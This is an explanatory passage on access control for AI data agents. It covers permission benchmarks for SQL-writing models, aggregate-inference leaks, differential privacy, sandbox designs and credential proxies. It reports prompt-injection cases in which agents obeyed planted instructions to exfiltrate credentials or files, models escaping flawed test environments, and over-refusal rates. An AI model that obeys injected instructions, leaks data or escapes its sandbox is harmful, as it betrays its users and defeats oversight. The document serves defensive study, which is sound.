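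The policy depends on `current_user`, so the agent has to log in as the person asking. If it uses a shared service account, `current_user` is the same for everyone and the policy can't apply different rules to different people. Wang and colleagues list shared accounts among the eight weaknesses they identify in data agents. Some companies keep the shared account and have the orchestrator write the user's name into a session setting that the policy reads. This is safe only if the generated SQL can't change the setting.

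Using a view can also bypass row-level security. By default, a PostgreSQL view reads its table with the rights of the view's owner, and row-level security normally exempts the table's owner. If one administrator owns both, the `team_travel` view would show Ben all twelve teams. PostgreSQL can use the reader's rights instead, but only if someone turns that option on.

### Asking the model to follow the rules

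A company could instead put the access rules in the model's instructions. This is easier than configuring a database, and it works badly.

*MemArena* (2026) gave five open models items of personal memory, each correctly labeled "allow" or "deny". The models still disclosed the protected fact in 71 to 99 percent of the cases where they should have withheld it. They were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so a leading model might do better. *ARBITER* (2025) used a model as a dedicated filter for documents and queries and reached 85 percent accuracy on synthetic roles, which the paper acknowledges is too low for a company to deploy.

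#### The test and the benchmark

Researchers can measure compliance more exactly in SQL, because a query names the tables and columns it uses. Fei and Yang describe a permission as a combination of a table, a column and an operation, such as reading or deleting. If Perm(Y) is the set of permissions that a query Y needs and Π is the set that the user's role holds, the rule is:

Allow Y if Perm(Y) ⊆ Π. Otherwise, deny it.

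The query for Dana needs permission to read four columns of `expenses`: `employee`, `team`, `amount` and `quarter`. It needs `quarter` even though that column appears only in the condition. A role without permission to read `employee` would fail the test here but pass it for a query that requests team totals.

The benchmark, published in July 2026, adds roles to three existing collections of questions with expert-written reference queries. Spider and BIRD contain only questions that can be answered by reading data. The third, LiveSQLBench, imitates company work and includes commands that change data. A language model invented plausible roles for each of 53 databases, and four experts reviewed them. They accepted 28 sets on first review and 16 after one revision, and corrected the other nine by hand. Pairing 3,160 questions with these roles gave 21,502 test cases. In each case, a model received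 the question, the table descriptions and the role's permissions, and had to write a query or refuse.

Fei and Yang tested 13 models, all of them given the same instructions. They counted a violation if the model wrote a query when it should have refused, or if the query used anything outside the role's permissions. They counted an over-refusal if the model declined a permitted question. The table gives both for five of the models, as percentages of all cases:

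| Model | Spider: violations / over-refusals | BIRD: violations / over-refusals | LiveSQLBench: violations / over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6 / 2.0 | 10.5 / 0.7 | 17.8 / 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 / 3.0 | 7.7 / 1.8 | 13.3 / 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 2.1 / 2.4 | 8.8 / 1.4 | 26.8 / 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 / 2.1 | 21.2 / 0.9 | 35.3 / 3.8 |
| Snowflake-R1-7B | 48.7 / 0.1 | 65.1 / 0.1 | 82.0 / 0.3 |

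The correct response was to refuse in 47 percent of the Spider cases, 65 percent of the BIRD cases and 76 percent of the LiveSQLBench cases. A model that ignored permissions would have violation rates at least about that high. Snowflake-R1-7B, a model trained specifically to write SQL, did no better than this. GPT-5 did much better, but its 10.5 percent violation rate on BIRD could still mean that it answered about one in six of the questions it should have refused. The successors to these models may well make fewer mistakes.

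#### Violations that would not leak data

The violation rate includes queries that don't leak forbidden data. Fei and Yang broke down the violations of GPT-5 mini on BIRD, and about two thirds of them used only permitted columns. In these cases, the model should have refused because the question needed forbidden data, but it answered a different question using permitted data. Access control in the database can't catch this failure because the query itself is allowed, so the user would get a wrong answer that looks right.

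This also explains why GPT-5 mini's violations rose from 12.7 to 26.8 percent when the researchers hid the forbidden columns from it. The number of forbidden questions it answered correctly fell from 43 to about 30 per round of tests, so it leaked less but gave more misleading answers. For the coding version of DeepSeek V3.2, hiding the columns reduced violations and also cut correct answers to forbidden questions from 329 to 54.

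After Fei and Yang trained a small SQL model on examples of permitted and forbidden questions, its access violations on the Spider benchmark fell from about 50 to 5.6 percent, but its wrongful refusals rose to 20.4 percent of all cases. In a small trial with row-level rules on five databases, GPT-5 violated the rules in 2.2 percent of cases and wrongly refused in 9.2 percent.

#### An earlier study with a second model as checker

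In *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (October 2025), Klisura, Khoury and colleagues tested four smaller models: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They adapted Spider and BIRD by giving each database four roles with progressively less access. In one arrangement, a single model read the permissions and either wrote the query or refused. In the other, one model wrote the query without seeing the permissions, and a second model decided whether the user could run it.

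They scored refusals with F1, which combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden requests that the model refused; a perfect score is 1. Without worked examples in the instructions, the separate checker raised GPT-4o-mini's score on Spider from 0.797 to 0.877, and Mistral-7B's from 0.599 to 0.874. Even so, GPT-4o-mini with the checker let through about 14 percent of forbidden requests on Spider. Performance was worse with long policies, which real companies have. On BIRD, with GPT-4o-mini in both roles, the score fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones.

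Both studies used ordinary code to determine the correct decisions, comparing the permissions a reference query needs with those the role has. A company can run the same comparison on each query the model writes, so it doesn't need a second model to check queries against explicit table and column rules. Fei and Yang want enforcement to remain in the database. Telling the model about the permissions still helps, because it can then avoid queries that will fail and explain to Dana why it can't answer.

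### What permitted queries reveal together

Queries that each pass the permission test can together leak restricted data. Suppose the company lets Dana see the average salary of any group of employees but no individual salary. She asks for the average for a team of five and gets 62,000, then asks for the average for the team without one colleague and gets 60,000. The five salaries add up to 5 × 62,000 = 310,000 and the remaining four to 4 × 60,000 = 240,000, so that colleague earns 70,000.

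Users can also infer restricted data without averages. Fei and Yang give the example of a role that may not read salaries but may read hourly wages and hours worked, which can be used to estimate salaries. Their benchmark doesn't test for such inferences, so a model with no recorded violations could still leak restricted data this way.

Statisticians knew long before language models that someone allowed to see only totals or averages can work out one person's value by comparing a query that includes that person with one that doesn't. Agents make this easier to exploit. A person has to think of the right pair of queries, while a generated program can go through a whole department, leaving out one employee at a time. An agent might even do this without being told to, if a user asks which employees are paid unusually well and the agent looks for a way around its lack of permission to read individual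 salaries.

#### Cumulative leakage in *Data Agents Under Attack*

In a June 2026 study, Wang and colleagues tried 14 kinds of attack on four open-source data agents and two commercial services. They usually ran 25 tests of each kind per system and repeated the tests on one of the agents with three other models, for a total of 3,075 tests. Two of the attacks rebuild protected data from permitted queries. In the first, the user asks the questions one by one. In the second, the user states a goal and the agent plans the queries itself.

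| System | User asks step by step | Agent plans the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-source agents | 8% to 44% | 20% to 40% |
| BigQuery | 12% | 12% |
| Databricks Genie | 0% | 4% |

The percentages are the shares of tests in which the attack succeeded. The commercial services did better, but each of their figures comes from 25 tests. A figure of 4 percent is therefore one successful attack, and finding none would be unsurprising even if the true rate were 5 percent. One open-source agent, DataInterpreter, often failed to connect to the database, so a low rate for it doesn't indicate a good defence.

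The success rate also depended on the model. In the agent DB-GPT, the step-by-step attack succeeded in 44 percent of tests with DeepSeek-V3.2, 32 percent with Gemini 3 Flash, 28 percent with GPT-5.2 and 16 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the agent planned the steps, the rate was 40 percent with DeepSeek and between 4 and 8 percent with the other three. Models that refuse a suspicious goal may still answer a series of questions that each look harmless.

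These rates don't measure inference from aggregates alone, because Wang and colleagues attribute both attacks to two weaknesses: the shared account with excessive rights and the lack of control over cumulative disclosure. Some of the successful attempts might therefore have failed if each user had a separate login. The study also counted any unauthorised effect as a success, so the rates don't show how often an attacker recovered an exact value.

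A related attack plants a false statement in the data about what the user may access. It succeeded in 24 to 56 percent of tests on the open-source agents and in none on the two commercial services. Databricks Genie often cited its security policy when it refused an attack, and the researchers recommend keeping such policies in the model's context throughout a session. Even if the false statement misled the model, a database that applies the user's own permissions would block unauthorized queries, but it would still answer both of Dana's questions about averages.

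### Query limits, minimum groups and noise

Wang and colleagues name limits on the number of queries, minimum group sizes and differential privacy as missing controls that address cumulative leakage, though each has a drawback for honest users.

A query limit caps how many queries someone may run in a given period. It slows a program that collects the salaries of a whole department, but the attack on one colleague's salary needs only two queries. Dana's travel question needs twelve, so any limit that permits her ordinary work also lets her learn one salary. Two employees can also get around the limit by dividing the queries between them.

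With a minimum group size of five, the database would reject the query for the average over four people. Dana could get round this with larger groups. If the salaries in a department of 50 total 3,050,000 and those of everyone except one colleague total 2,980,000, the difference is again 70,000, and both groups are well above the minimum. To prevent this, the database has to keep a record of earlier queries and reject any new query whose group differs from an earlier one by too few people. It would then also reject some harmless queries. If the company applied the minimum to travel spending, Dana's list would omit a team of four, even if it was the team that overspent.

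Differential privacy adds random noise to answers, and limits how much any answer can depend on one person. Let D and D′ be two versions of a database that differ only in one person's record. A method M for answering queries is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, changing one person's salary can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

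One standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution. The average size of the noise is the largest change one person can cause in the answer, divided by ε. If salaries lie between 0 and 100,000, one person can change the average of five by up to 20,000. With ε = 1, the noise has an average size of 20,000, so the true average of 62,000 might be reported as 45,000 or 80,000. If Dana tried to calculate her colleague's salary from two such answers, her result would be off by 150,000 on average, so she would learn almost nothing. For a company of 5,000 employees, the noise in the average salary would be only about 20.

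Differential privacy thus suits statistics about many people but makes statistics about few people too noisy to be useful. Dana's question has the same problem. If one traveller can account for up to 5,000 of a team's spending, then with ε = 1 the noise added to the team's total would average 5,000 in size, and a team that exceeded its limit by 300 would appear on her list more or less at random. An expense report has to be exact, so a view with team totals is a better control for it.

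The database still needs a query limit even with the noise. If it added fresh noise each time, Dana could ask the same question hundreds of times and average the answers. The values of ε add up over successive queries, so the company has to set a total and refuse further questions once she has used it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds similar trade-offs in document search, where privacy controls commonly reduce usefulness, speed or the quality of the results.

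What Dana already knows, which no database records, also affects what she can work out. If four members of the team of five tell each other their salaries, they can calculate the fifth from the team average of 62,000. That takes one query, which meets the minimum group size and barely counts toward a query limit, so only the noise, of the three controls, would protect their colleague.

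## Sandboxes for generated programs

The access rules in a document store or database apply only to requests that reach it. They don't protect the other files and stored keys on the computer where a generated program runs. A sandbox is supposed to block access to those, so that the program can get company data only through the functions it is given.

### What a sandbox controls

A program can't open a file or a network connection by itself. It has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, by making a system call. A sandbox either limits which calls the host's kernel will carry out (the host is the computer that the sandbox runs on) or puts other software between the program and that kernel. It can control five things:

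- Files: which ones the program can read or change.
- Network: which addresses it can contact.
- Processes: which other running programs it can see, start or stop.
- Memory: how much it can use, and whether it can read memory that belongs to other programs.
- Time: how long it can run, and how much of the processor it gets.

Anthropic's container for generated programs has most of these kinds of limits. A program can use only the files in its workspace, has no network connection, and gets one processor, 5 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of disk space. When a program calls functions, each block of its Python code can run for at most 90 seconds. Dana's program needs far less memory than the limit because it only adds up a quarter's expenses. If the model wrote a loop that never ended, the time limit would stop it.

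### Six kinds of sandbox

The table runs roughly from the weakest separation to the strongest.

| Sandbox | What enforces the boundary | What the program still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted interpreter | The language's own software | The application's process, memory and permissions |
| Process limits | The host's kernel | The kernel, and any files the limits leave open |
| Container | The host's kernel, through several limits at once | The kernel |
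| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | The hardware, and a small set of the host kernel's calls |
| WebAssembly runtime | The runtime, for example a web browser | The runtime's process and the functions it supplies |
| Small virtual machine | The processor and a small monitor program | The hardware, and the parts of the host's kernel that the monitor uses |

#### Restricted interpreters and process limits

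The simplest agents pass the model's code to Python's `eval` function, which runs it inside the application. Developers may try to secure this by searching the code for forbidden commands or by removing dangerous functions from the Python interpreter that runs it. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* warns that such measures are rarely sufficient. A filter may block one module but miss another that does the same job, or miss a library that gives access to the blocked module. Any code that gets past the filter has all the application's permissions.

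Process limits are safer because the kernel enforces them no matter how the model wrote the code. When Anthropic's coding agent runs commands on Linux, bubblewrap limits which files they can access, and a relay sends their network traffic to a proxy that can refuse connections. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) states that the limits also cover any script or program that a command starts. A filter that reads only the command would miss those.

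#### Containers

A Linux container uses several kernel features to give a program its own view of files, processes and network connections, cap its memory and processor use, and restrict its system calls. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, consider the restriction on system calls the most important of these for security. Some programs won't run if the container permits too few calls. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, needs 224. But permitting more calls lets the program reach more of the kernel's code, and a bug anywhere in that code may let it escape the container. gVisor's *Security Model* mentions one such bug, Dirty Cow, which could give an ordinary program control of memory belonging to the system.

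#### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source system from Google, puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the program and the host. The Sentry intercepts the program's system calls and carries them out with its own code, so no call goes straight through to the host. It still needs the host for some work, but only through a short list of calls. In the strictest configuration, it can't open files or create network connections on the host, and a separate process handles the files. An attacker would usually need one flaw in the Sentry and another in the few host calls that it can make.

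The extra layer slows programs down. In a post published by gVisor (2021), engineers at the Chinese payments company Ant reported an overhead below 1 percent for 70 percent of their applications, and below 3 percent for another 25 percent. They had first spent considerable effort removing bottlenecks, so a new user may see more overhead. According to gVisor's *Production guide*, programs that mostly calculate lose little or no speed, while programs that use disks or networks heavily slow down. Dana's program mostly waits for function results and adds up numbers, so she would hardly notice the slowdown.

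gVisor provides little protection against side channels, through which one program infers another's data from traces such as timing on shared hardware. It also relies on the host to limit memory and processor use, and on network rules that somebody has to set for the container.

Customers can't tell from the word "container" whether they are getting this extra kernel. A plain Linux container relies on the host's kernel alone. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the code that Claude executes in the company's chat product runs in a gVisor container, which has the extra kernel.

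#### WebAssembly runtimes

WebAssembly is a compact code format that web browsers and some other runtimes can execute. A program in this format can use only the memory and functions that the runtime provides. NVIDIA suggests using Pyodide, a version of Python for WebAssembly, to run generated code in the user's browser. This would confine malicious code to that browser and keep it from damaging the shared server. Some programs would fail because Pyodide lacks a package they need. NVIDIA describes the method as lighter than containers or virtual machines, but gives no timings.

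The browser protects Dana's laptop from the generated code, but not necessarily her account. If the page that runs the code is logged in to the company's systems, the code may be able to make requests in her name. The company should therefore run the code on a separate page that has no access to her session.

#### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features separate the machine from the host. The generated program can use every system call that this inner kernel offers, because the design treats the kernel as untrusted. The main part of the host exposed to attack is the monitor, a program that supplies the machine's virtual disk and network card. QEMU, a common monitor, has more than 1.4 million lines of code. Amazon's Firecracker has about 50,000 and runs in another sandbox that permits only 24 system calls.

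Virtual machines typically take seconds to start. Agache and colleagues report that a Firecracker machine can start in 150 milliseconds with a production configuration, and that its monitor needs about 3 MB of memory, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. Navid's run of a question like Dana's took about 35 seconds, so the start-up time would add less than half a percent. Firecracker's disk access was slow, at about 13,000 small reads per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. The researchers worked for Amazon and measured their own product in 2020, but they published their scripts and data.

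The order in the table is not a strict ranking. gVisor warns against assuming that virtualisation hardware makes a system safer, because the software around a virtual machine can be more complex than a simple system call. The right choice also depends on who shares the machine. Before Firecracker, Amazon separated one customer's programs with containers and separated customers from each other with virtual machines. By the same reasoning, a provider that runs code for thousands of companies on shared hardware needs a stronger boundary than Dana's company would need on a server that does nothing else.

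### Why file limits need network limits

Anthropic argues that a sandbox must limit both network and file access, because neither limit works without the other. A program with unlimited network access can send out any secret it can read. If only its network access is limited, the program may change a file that software outside the sandbox later runs, and so regain access to the network.

An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows the danger of running an agent without file or network limits. A researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prepared prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt's set-up steps included reading the employee's cloud credentials and sending them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. That rate applies to one carefully written prompt, not to attacks in general. The instruction came from the agent's own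 user rather than a stranger's document, so the model had little basis for treating it as an attack. Either a file limit that hid the credentials or a network limit that blocked the address would have stopped the theft.

A developer can limit a sandbox's network access by removing its direct connections and leaving only a route to a proxy outside it. The proxy checks each requested address against a list of approved ones. This works well for blocking unlisted addresses, but it doesn't control what a program does at approved ones.

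Anthropic learned this from a flaw that outside researchers reported in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The agent had to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so their address was on the list. An attacker's file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the list. Anthropic then changed the proxy to pass only requests with the session's own token.

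Once a company approves a network address, a generated program can do anything there that the service allows. If Dana's company approved a file-sharing service, for example, a program could upload the budget sheets to a stranger's account on it. Dana's program doesn't need to contact any address, because the orchestrator makes its function calls, so the company can block them all.

### Credentials outside the sandbox

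A generated program can read anything inside its sandbox, including any credential that a developer puts there for convenience. The program might print the credential in an error message, which would put it into the model's context, or write it to a file that the company later shares. The PocketOS deletion began when an agent found a token that somebody had left in a file.

A proxy can avoid this by holding the real credential outside the sandbox. Anthropic describes how the web version of Claude Code does this for git, the system that programmers use to share code:

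1. The program in the sandbox sends its request to the proxy with a limited credential that Anthropic created for this purpose.
2. The proxy checks that credential and the content of the request. For instance, it refuses to upload code to any branch (a separate line of work within a project) except the one set for the session.
3. If the request passes, the proxy adds the user's real token and forwards it to GitHub.

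An attacker who takes over the sandbox never obtains the GitHub token, so they can't use it from another computer after the session ends. They can still send requests through the proxy during the session.

The check in the second step is therefore essential. Suppose Dana's company built a proxy that added her token to every request for the document store without checking anything else about it. The proxy would keep the token from her program, but the program could still read all 1,200 of her documents.

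When a program calls functions such as `read_document`, the orchestrator acts as this proxy and checks the calls against its rules on functions and arguments.

### What a reused sandbox keeps

A strong boundary around a sandbox doesn't separate two tasks that run inside it one after the other. Anthropic starts a new container for each request unless the developer sends the identifier of an earlier one, in which case the earlier files are still there. With programmatic tool calling, the program's variables also remain. After about five minutes without use, Anthropic saves the container's state, and a developer can restore it until 30 days after the container was created. The expiry time in Anthropic's response is misleading because it is a shorter value that keeps moving, not the 30-day limit.

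Suppose Dana's company reuses one container for all its analysts. Her program leaves behind a variable, `over`, that lists the overspending teams with their spending and limits. The next day, the agent runs a program in the same container for Ben, the contractor who may open only 9 of the 12 budget sheets. If that program prints `over`, Ben may learn the budget of a team whose sheet he isn't allowed to open. As with a saved summary, the store can't block this because it never receives a request.

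Reusing a sandbox can also let an attack in one task affect later ones. If an agent saves a supplier's document that contains a planted instruction, an agent working on a later task may open the file and follow the instruction. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more of their files and memory between sessions.

Companies can't avoid reusing containers altogether, because Anthropic requires the container's identifier when the orchestrator returns a function's result to a waiting program. The 25 function calls for Dana's question therefore have to share a container. But her company can give each request its own container and discard the identifier when the request ends. Later programs then can't access the data, although it may remain on Anthropic's servers for the rest of the 30 days.

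Amazon's Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand, reuses the same virtual machine for many calls because starting a new one each time would be slower. Agache and colleagues write that each machine serves only one customer's function, handles one call at a time, and lasts at most 12 hours. Variables still survive from one call to the next, so a company that ran generated programs through a single Lambda function could mix up Dana's and Ben's data, even though Amazon keeps its customers apart. By contrast, Anthropic's *How we approach security* says that Claude Code's cloud service shuts down a session's environment when the session ends.

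### Errors that leave code outside the boundary

Generated code can get around a sandbox without breaking gVisor or a virtual machine. The most obvious error is not isolating the code at all, as when an agent passes it to `eval` on the server. According to NVIDIA, malicious code can then compromise the application, and possibly the host and other users.

A boundary can also take effect too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports that Claude Code had run code before the user agreed to anything. In the most direct case, the agent read a project's settings at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Those settings could contain commands, so an attacker who wrote the project could run code on the machine of anyone who opened it. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making the agent wait for the user's answer before reading the settings.

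Another error is to check a file's path before working out where it leads. A folder that the program is allowed to use can contain a link to a file elsewhere on the machine. If the sandbox checks only the link's location, it lets the program reach the other file. Anthropic therefore tells developers to follow links first and then check the location they lead to.

Code can also run in the wrong place. Some developers give a model both Anthropic's hosted container and a function that runs commands on their own server. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes chooses the wrong one, or behaves as if files in one were also available in the other. Developers who provide only their own function can end up with both unexpectedly when they turn on web search, because current versions of the search function start a hosted container automatically. Anthropic recommends explaining the difference in the model's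 instructions. That should reduce mistakes, but a company shouldn't rely on instructions to keep a program off its server, and should sandbox its own command function too.

Anthropic concludes from experience with its own products that established components such as gVisor have been dependable, and that the software a company builds around them is often the weakest part. This is one company's account of its own failures, but it is plausible because skilled attackers have tested the established components for years, while a new proxy has been examined only by its developers. In 2026, capable models have also escaped test environments that were misconfigured or flawed. Developers should therefore assume that a model may find any gap they leave, even if nobody is attacking the system.

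### Does a sandbox keep the data safe?

A well-built sandbox protects the host from the program. It also protects other tenants, meaning the customers whose programs run on the same hardware, and it blocks network addresses that aren't on the approved list. Barring a flaw in the boundary, these protections hold even if an attacker wrote the whole program. It is tempting to conclude that the company's data are safe as well:

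1. A sandboxed program can reach only what is inside its sandbox.
2. The company's documents are outside it.
3. Therefore, the program can't reach the company's documents.

The first step is true of files and network connections but not of function calls, because the orchestrator runs each function outside the sandbox, with a credential that the program doesn't hold, and passes the result back in. The argument would be sound if the program couldn't call functions, but then it couldn't answer Dana's question.

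Suppose the model writes this program for her, with a broader search and no filter for budget sheets:

```python
ids = set()
for topic in ["travel", "budget", "team", "project", "staff"]:
    for hit in json.loads(await search_documents({"query": topic})):
        ids.add(hit["id"])

texts = {}
for i in ids:                                  # 1,000 documents
    texts[i] = await read_document({"id": i})
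```

The searches find 1,000 of the 1,200 documents that Dana may open, and the second loop reads all 1,000. The program opens no file outside its workspace and contacts no network address. If the documents average 20 kilobytes, they take up 20 megabytes, less than half a percent of the container's memory. The 90-second limit might interrupt the loop, but the model could continue it in another block of code because the variables would still be in memory.

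The store permits every read because Dana's token covers all the documents. The program reads at least 988 documents that aren't needed to answer her question, and the sandbox hasn't failed.

Data can also leave through functions. The container has no internet connection, but `send_message` runs on a company server that has one. If the orchestrator accepts the call, the program can send all 1,000 texts to an outside address. The gVisor project makes the general point about services that a sandboxed program can reach: "A sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture."

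The argument works if the functions are treated as part of the boundary and made just as strict. If `read_document` accepts only the 40 travel documents, the program can't open the other 9,960. However, the policy on function calls, not the sandbox, then protects those documents, and a company that has bought a sandbox still has to write that policy.

The policy on function calls depends in turn on the sandbox. A program that could read the orchestrator's files or memory might use the orchestrator's credential to access the data store directly, where the policy doesn't apply. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) treat the two as complementary controls and recommend both running code in a sandbox and limiting the agent's functions at each step.

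A limit on the number of reads would also help in Dana's case. If the orchestrator allowed 40 for her request, the loop would stop at the 41st document. Limits on memory and processor time can't replace it, because reading a thousand short documents uses hardly more of either than reading forty.

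## Functions and programs on the user's own device

A sandbox on a server starts nearly empty and the company decides what to add, but Dana's laptop already holds much that a travel report doesn't need. Her browser has open sessions with the document store, the finance system and her mail. A developer tool has saved a key on the disk, and her tax return is in a folder next to her work. A synchronised folder keeps copies of, say, 300 of the 1,200 documents she may open.

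A program that starts under Dana's account normally inherits access to all of this, because the operating system applies her permissions to every program she starts. This is ambient authority, as in the data store, but here it extends to her private files and to every service with an open session. It also lets a program bypass the company's other controls. The orchestrator can limit `read_document` to 40 identifiers, but a program on the laptop can open the 300 synchronised copies as ordinary files, without sending the store a request that it could refuse or log.

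Phones are stricter than laptops because their operating systems keep each app's files separate and ask the user before an app can use photos or contacts. Browsers also keep web pages from accessing the laptop's files, but an agent that controls the browser itself can use every site where the user is logged in.

Agents can also add to the credentials on a device. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers, holds keys for all the services it works with. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, warned that some users had left OpenClaw's administration page open to the internet (Krebs on Security, 2026). Anyone who found such a page could read every credential the agent used. O'Reilly found hundreds of exposed servers in a quick search.

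### Three designs

#### A local agent that runs commands

A local agent's orchestrator runs on the laptop, even if the model runs on a vendor's servers. When the model outputs a command, the orchestrator executes it on the laptop. Claude Code and OpenClaw both work this way. The operating system can limit such an agent, but only if either Dana or the agent's developer or whoever manages the laptop has set the limits. The store can't restrict the agent more than it restricts Dana. If the agent uses her saved session, the store's log records the agent's actions as Dana's. Giving the agent its own token helps only if the agent can't find Dana's on the same disk.

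The upload flaw in Claude Cowork exposed a similar problem on Anthropic's own servers. Anthropic explains that requests from Cowork look the same to the server as requests from any other program. The company therefore put its new token check in the agent's virtual machine on the user's computer, the only place where software could determine where a request came from.

#### A remote agent that calls the device

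Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. When the agent needs a file from Dana's laptop, it requests it through Anthropic's desktop app there. The agent can reach only the folders that Dana has connected, and Anthropic's software checks each call against her permissions before running it. If the app is offline, the agent can't reach the laptop. Dana, her company and Anthropic can set limits in this design, but any file the agent opens goes to Anthropic's servers for processing.

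How much of Cowork's access the store can detect depends on how Cowork reaches the data. If Cowork reads a synchronised copy, the store receives no request. If it goes through Dana's browser, the request carries her session and looks like her own. Cowork can also use a connector, a direct link between Anthropic's servers and the store. Those requests come from Anthropic with a separate token, so the store should be able to identify them.

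The page where Dana types her request doesn't necessarily show where the program runs. Claude Code's Remote Control feature also lets her give instructions from a web page, but the code runs on her own machine. Anthropic notes that this involves no cloud machine or sandbox.

#### An agent that operates the screen or browser

An agent can also work without functions for particular services by taking screenshots, moving the mouse and typing, so it can use any application that the user can. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* points out that Cowork does this on the user's actual desktop, outside the virtual machine that normally contains its work. Claude has to get permission for each application. This is a real limit when the application does only one thing, like a calculator, but permission to use a browser may cover the document store, the payroll site and the user's bank. The operating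 system controls which application receives a click, but it cannot distinguish a click that opens a budget sheet from one that deletes it.

The agent's requests reach the store through Dana's usual browser and session, so nothing identifies the agent except perhaps the speed of the requests. If the company wants the store to distinguish the agent from Dana, it can give the agent a separate browser profile and its own account. The store can then give that account fewer rights than Dana has.

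### Sandboxing a command on the laptop

Suppose Dana uses Claude Code on her laptop, and the model writes the travel report as a script and asks to run it. Anthropic documents what happens:

1. Dana turns the sandbox on, because Claude Code leaves it off by default. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code normally runs commands without it.
2. Claude Code starts the script within limits that the operating system enforces, using bubblewrap on Linux or Seatbelt on a Mac. The script can change files only in the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders Dana has added. It can read almost everything else on the disk.
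3. The script can reach the network only through a proxy, which runs on the laptop outside the sandbox. The proxy's list of allowed hosts starts empty, and in the ordinary mode Dana has to approve each new one.
4. Any program that the script starts inherits the same limits.
5. If the sandbox causes the script to fail, Claude may ask to run it again without the sandbox. Dana normally has to approve this, but if she has an existing rule that allows the command, the rule also approves the second attempt and she sees no prompt.

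The weakest of these defaults is the permission to read. The script could open Dana's tax return, the saved key and all 300 synchronised documents, and send them to any approved host that accepts uploads. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect. Dana can list files and folders that commands may not read, or turn on a setting that blocks most of her home folder. She can also have the proxy hold a real key and give the script a placeholder.

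Writing is more tightly controlled than reading. Even in the working folder, a command can't change Claude Code's settings files. Otherwise, it could add another command there that Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox.

The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's functions for reading and editing files run outside it, as do local MCP servers. If Dana blocks commands from reading the folder that holds her keys, the Read function can still open it unless a separate permission rule forbids that. She can confine all of these by running Claude Code itself in a container or virtual machine. Anthropic warns that even then, an agent with any network access can leak whatever data it can read.

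The sandbox sometimes blocks legitimate work. Most database drivers ignore the proxy settings, so a script that connects directly to the finance database fails even if Dana has approved the host. She can exempt the script from the sandbox, but it then runs with her full access to files and the network. If the script is in the working folder, Claude can also rewrite it before it runs. Exempting one script could therefore undo most of the protection.

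Claude Code can't use this sandbox on Windows itself, only inside a Linux environment that Microsoft supplies for Windows.

Local Cowork sessions use a stricter boundary for code. Programs run in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has selected, so nobody has to list private folders to exclude. Anthropic chose this design because office workers, unlike most programmers, can't easily judge whether a shell command is safe. It offers three levels of access to a folder: read only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. However, Cowork's own file functions and local MCP servers run directly on the computer, outside the virtual machine. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software that a user or administrator decides to install.

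### Separate accounts and permissions for each agent

When an agent runs under its own operating-system account, the computer checks that account's rights instead of the user's. Microsoft announced separate agent accounts for Windows 11 in October 2025 and began a gradual release to volunteer testers that November. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) says that an agent acting for a user runs under a standard account, which has no administrator rights. Each agent also works in its own Windows session, with its own desktop, while the user keeps working in a separate one.

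The agent no longer gets access to Dana's files automatically. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists six folders in her profile that the agent can ask to use: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In later test versions, Dana can set each agent's access to always allow, ask every time or never allow, much like app permissions on a phone.

The folder permissions are much too coarse for a travel report, because one choice covers all six folders and lets the agent change files as well as read them. If Dana's synchronised folder is inside Documents, the agent can access all 300 copies and perhaps her tax return. Even if she chooses "never", the agent can still open folders shared by all accounts on the computer and run applications installed for everyone. A sandbox that allows access to only one project folder would limit the agent's file access more precisely.

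The separate account makes it easier to find out who did what. Microsoft wants people to be able to distinguish an agent's actions from the user's, and Windows can record them under different names. But this separation applies only on the laptop. If the agent signs in to the document store as Dana from its own Windows account, its actions there still appear as Dana's.

Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* also describes running an agent in the user's session, without a separate account. Windows can tag the agent's processes and tokens so that administrators can attribute them to the agent. The tags don't restrict the agent, so Windows or the agent's developer has to limit its access to files and the network.

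In June 2026, Microsoft released an early preview of software for setting such limits, called Microsoft Execution Containers. A developer specifies what the agent may access, and Windows enforces those limits. Microsoft wants agents to work without "the full authority of the user's session" (*Windows platform security for AI agents*, 2026). But the project's documentation at the time advised against treating any configuration as a security boundary, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft recasts Windows as a platform* (2026). Dana's company could have experimented with that version but shouldn't have relied on it to protect its data.

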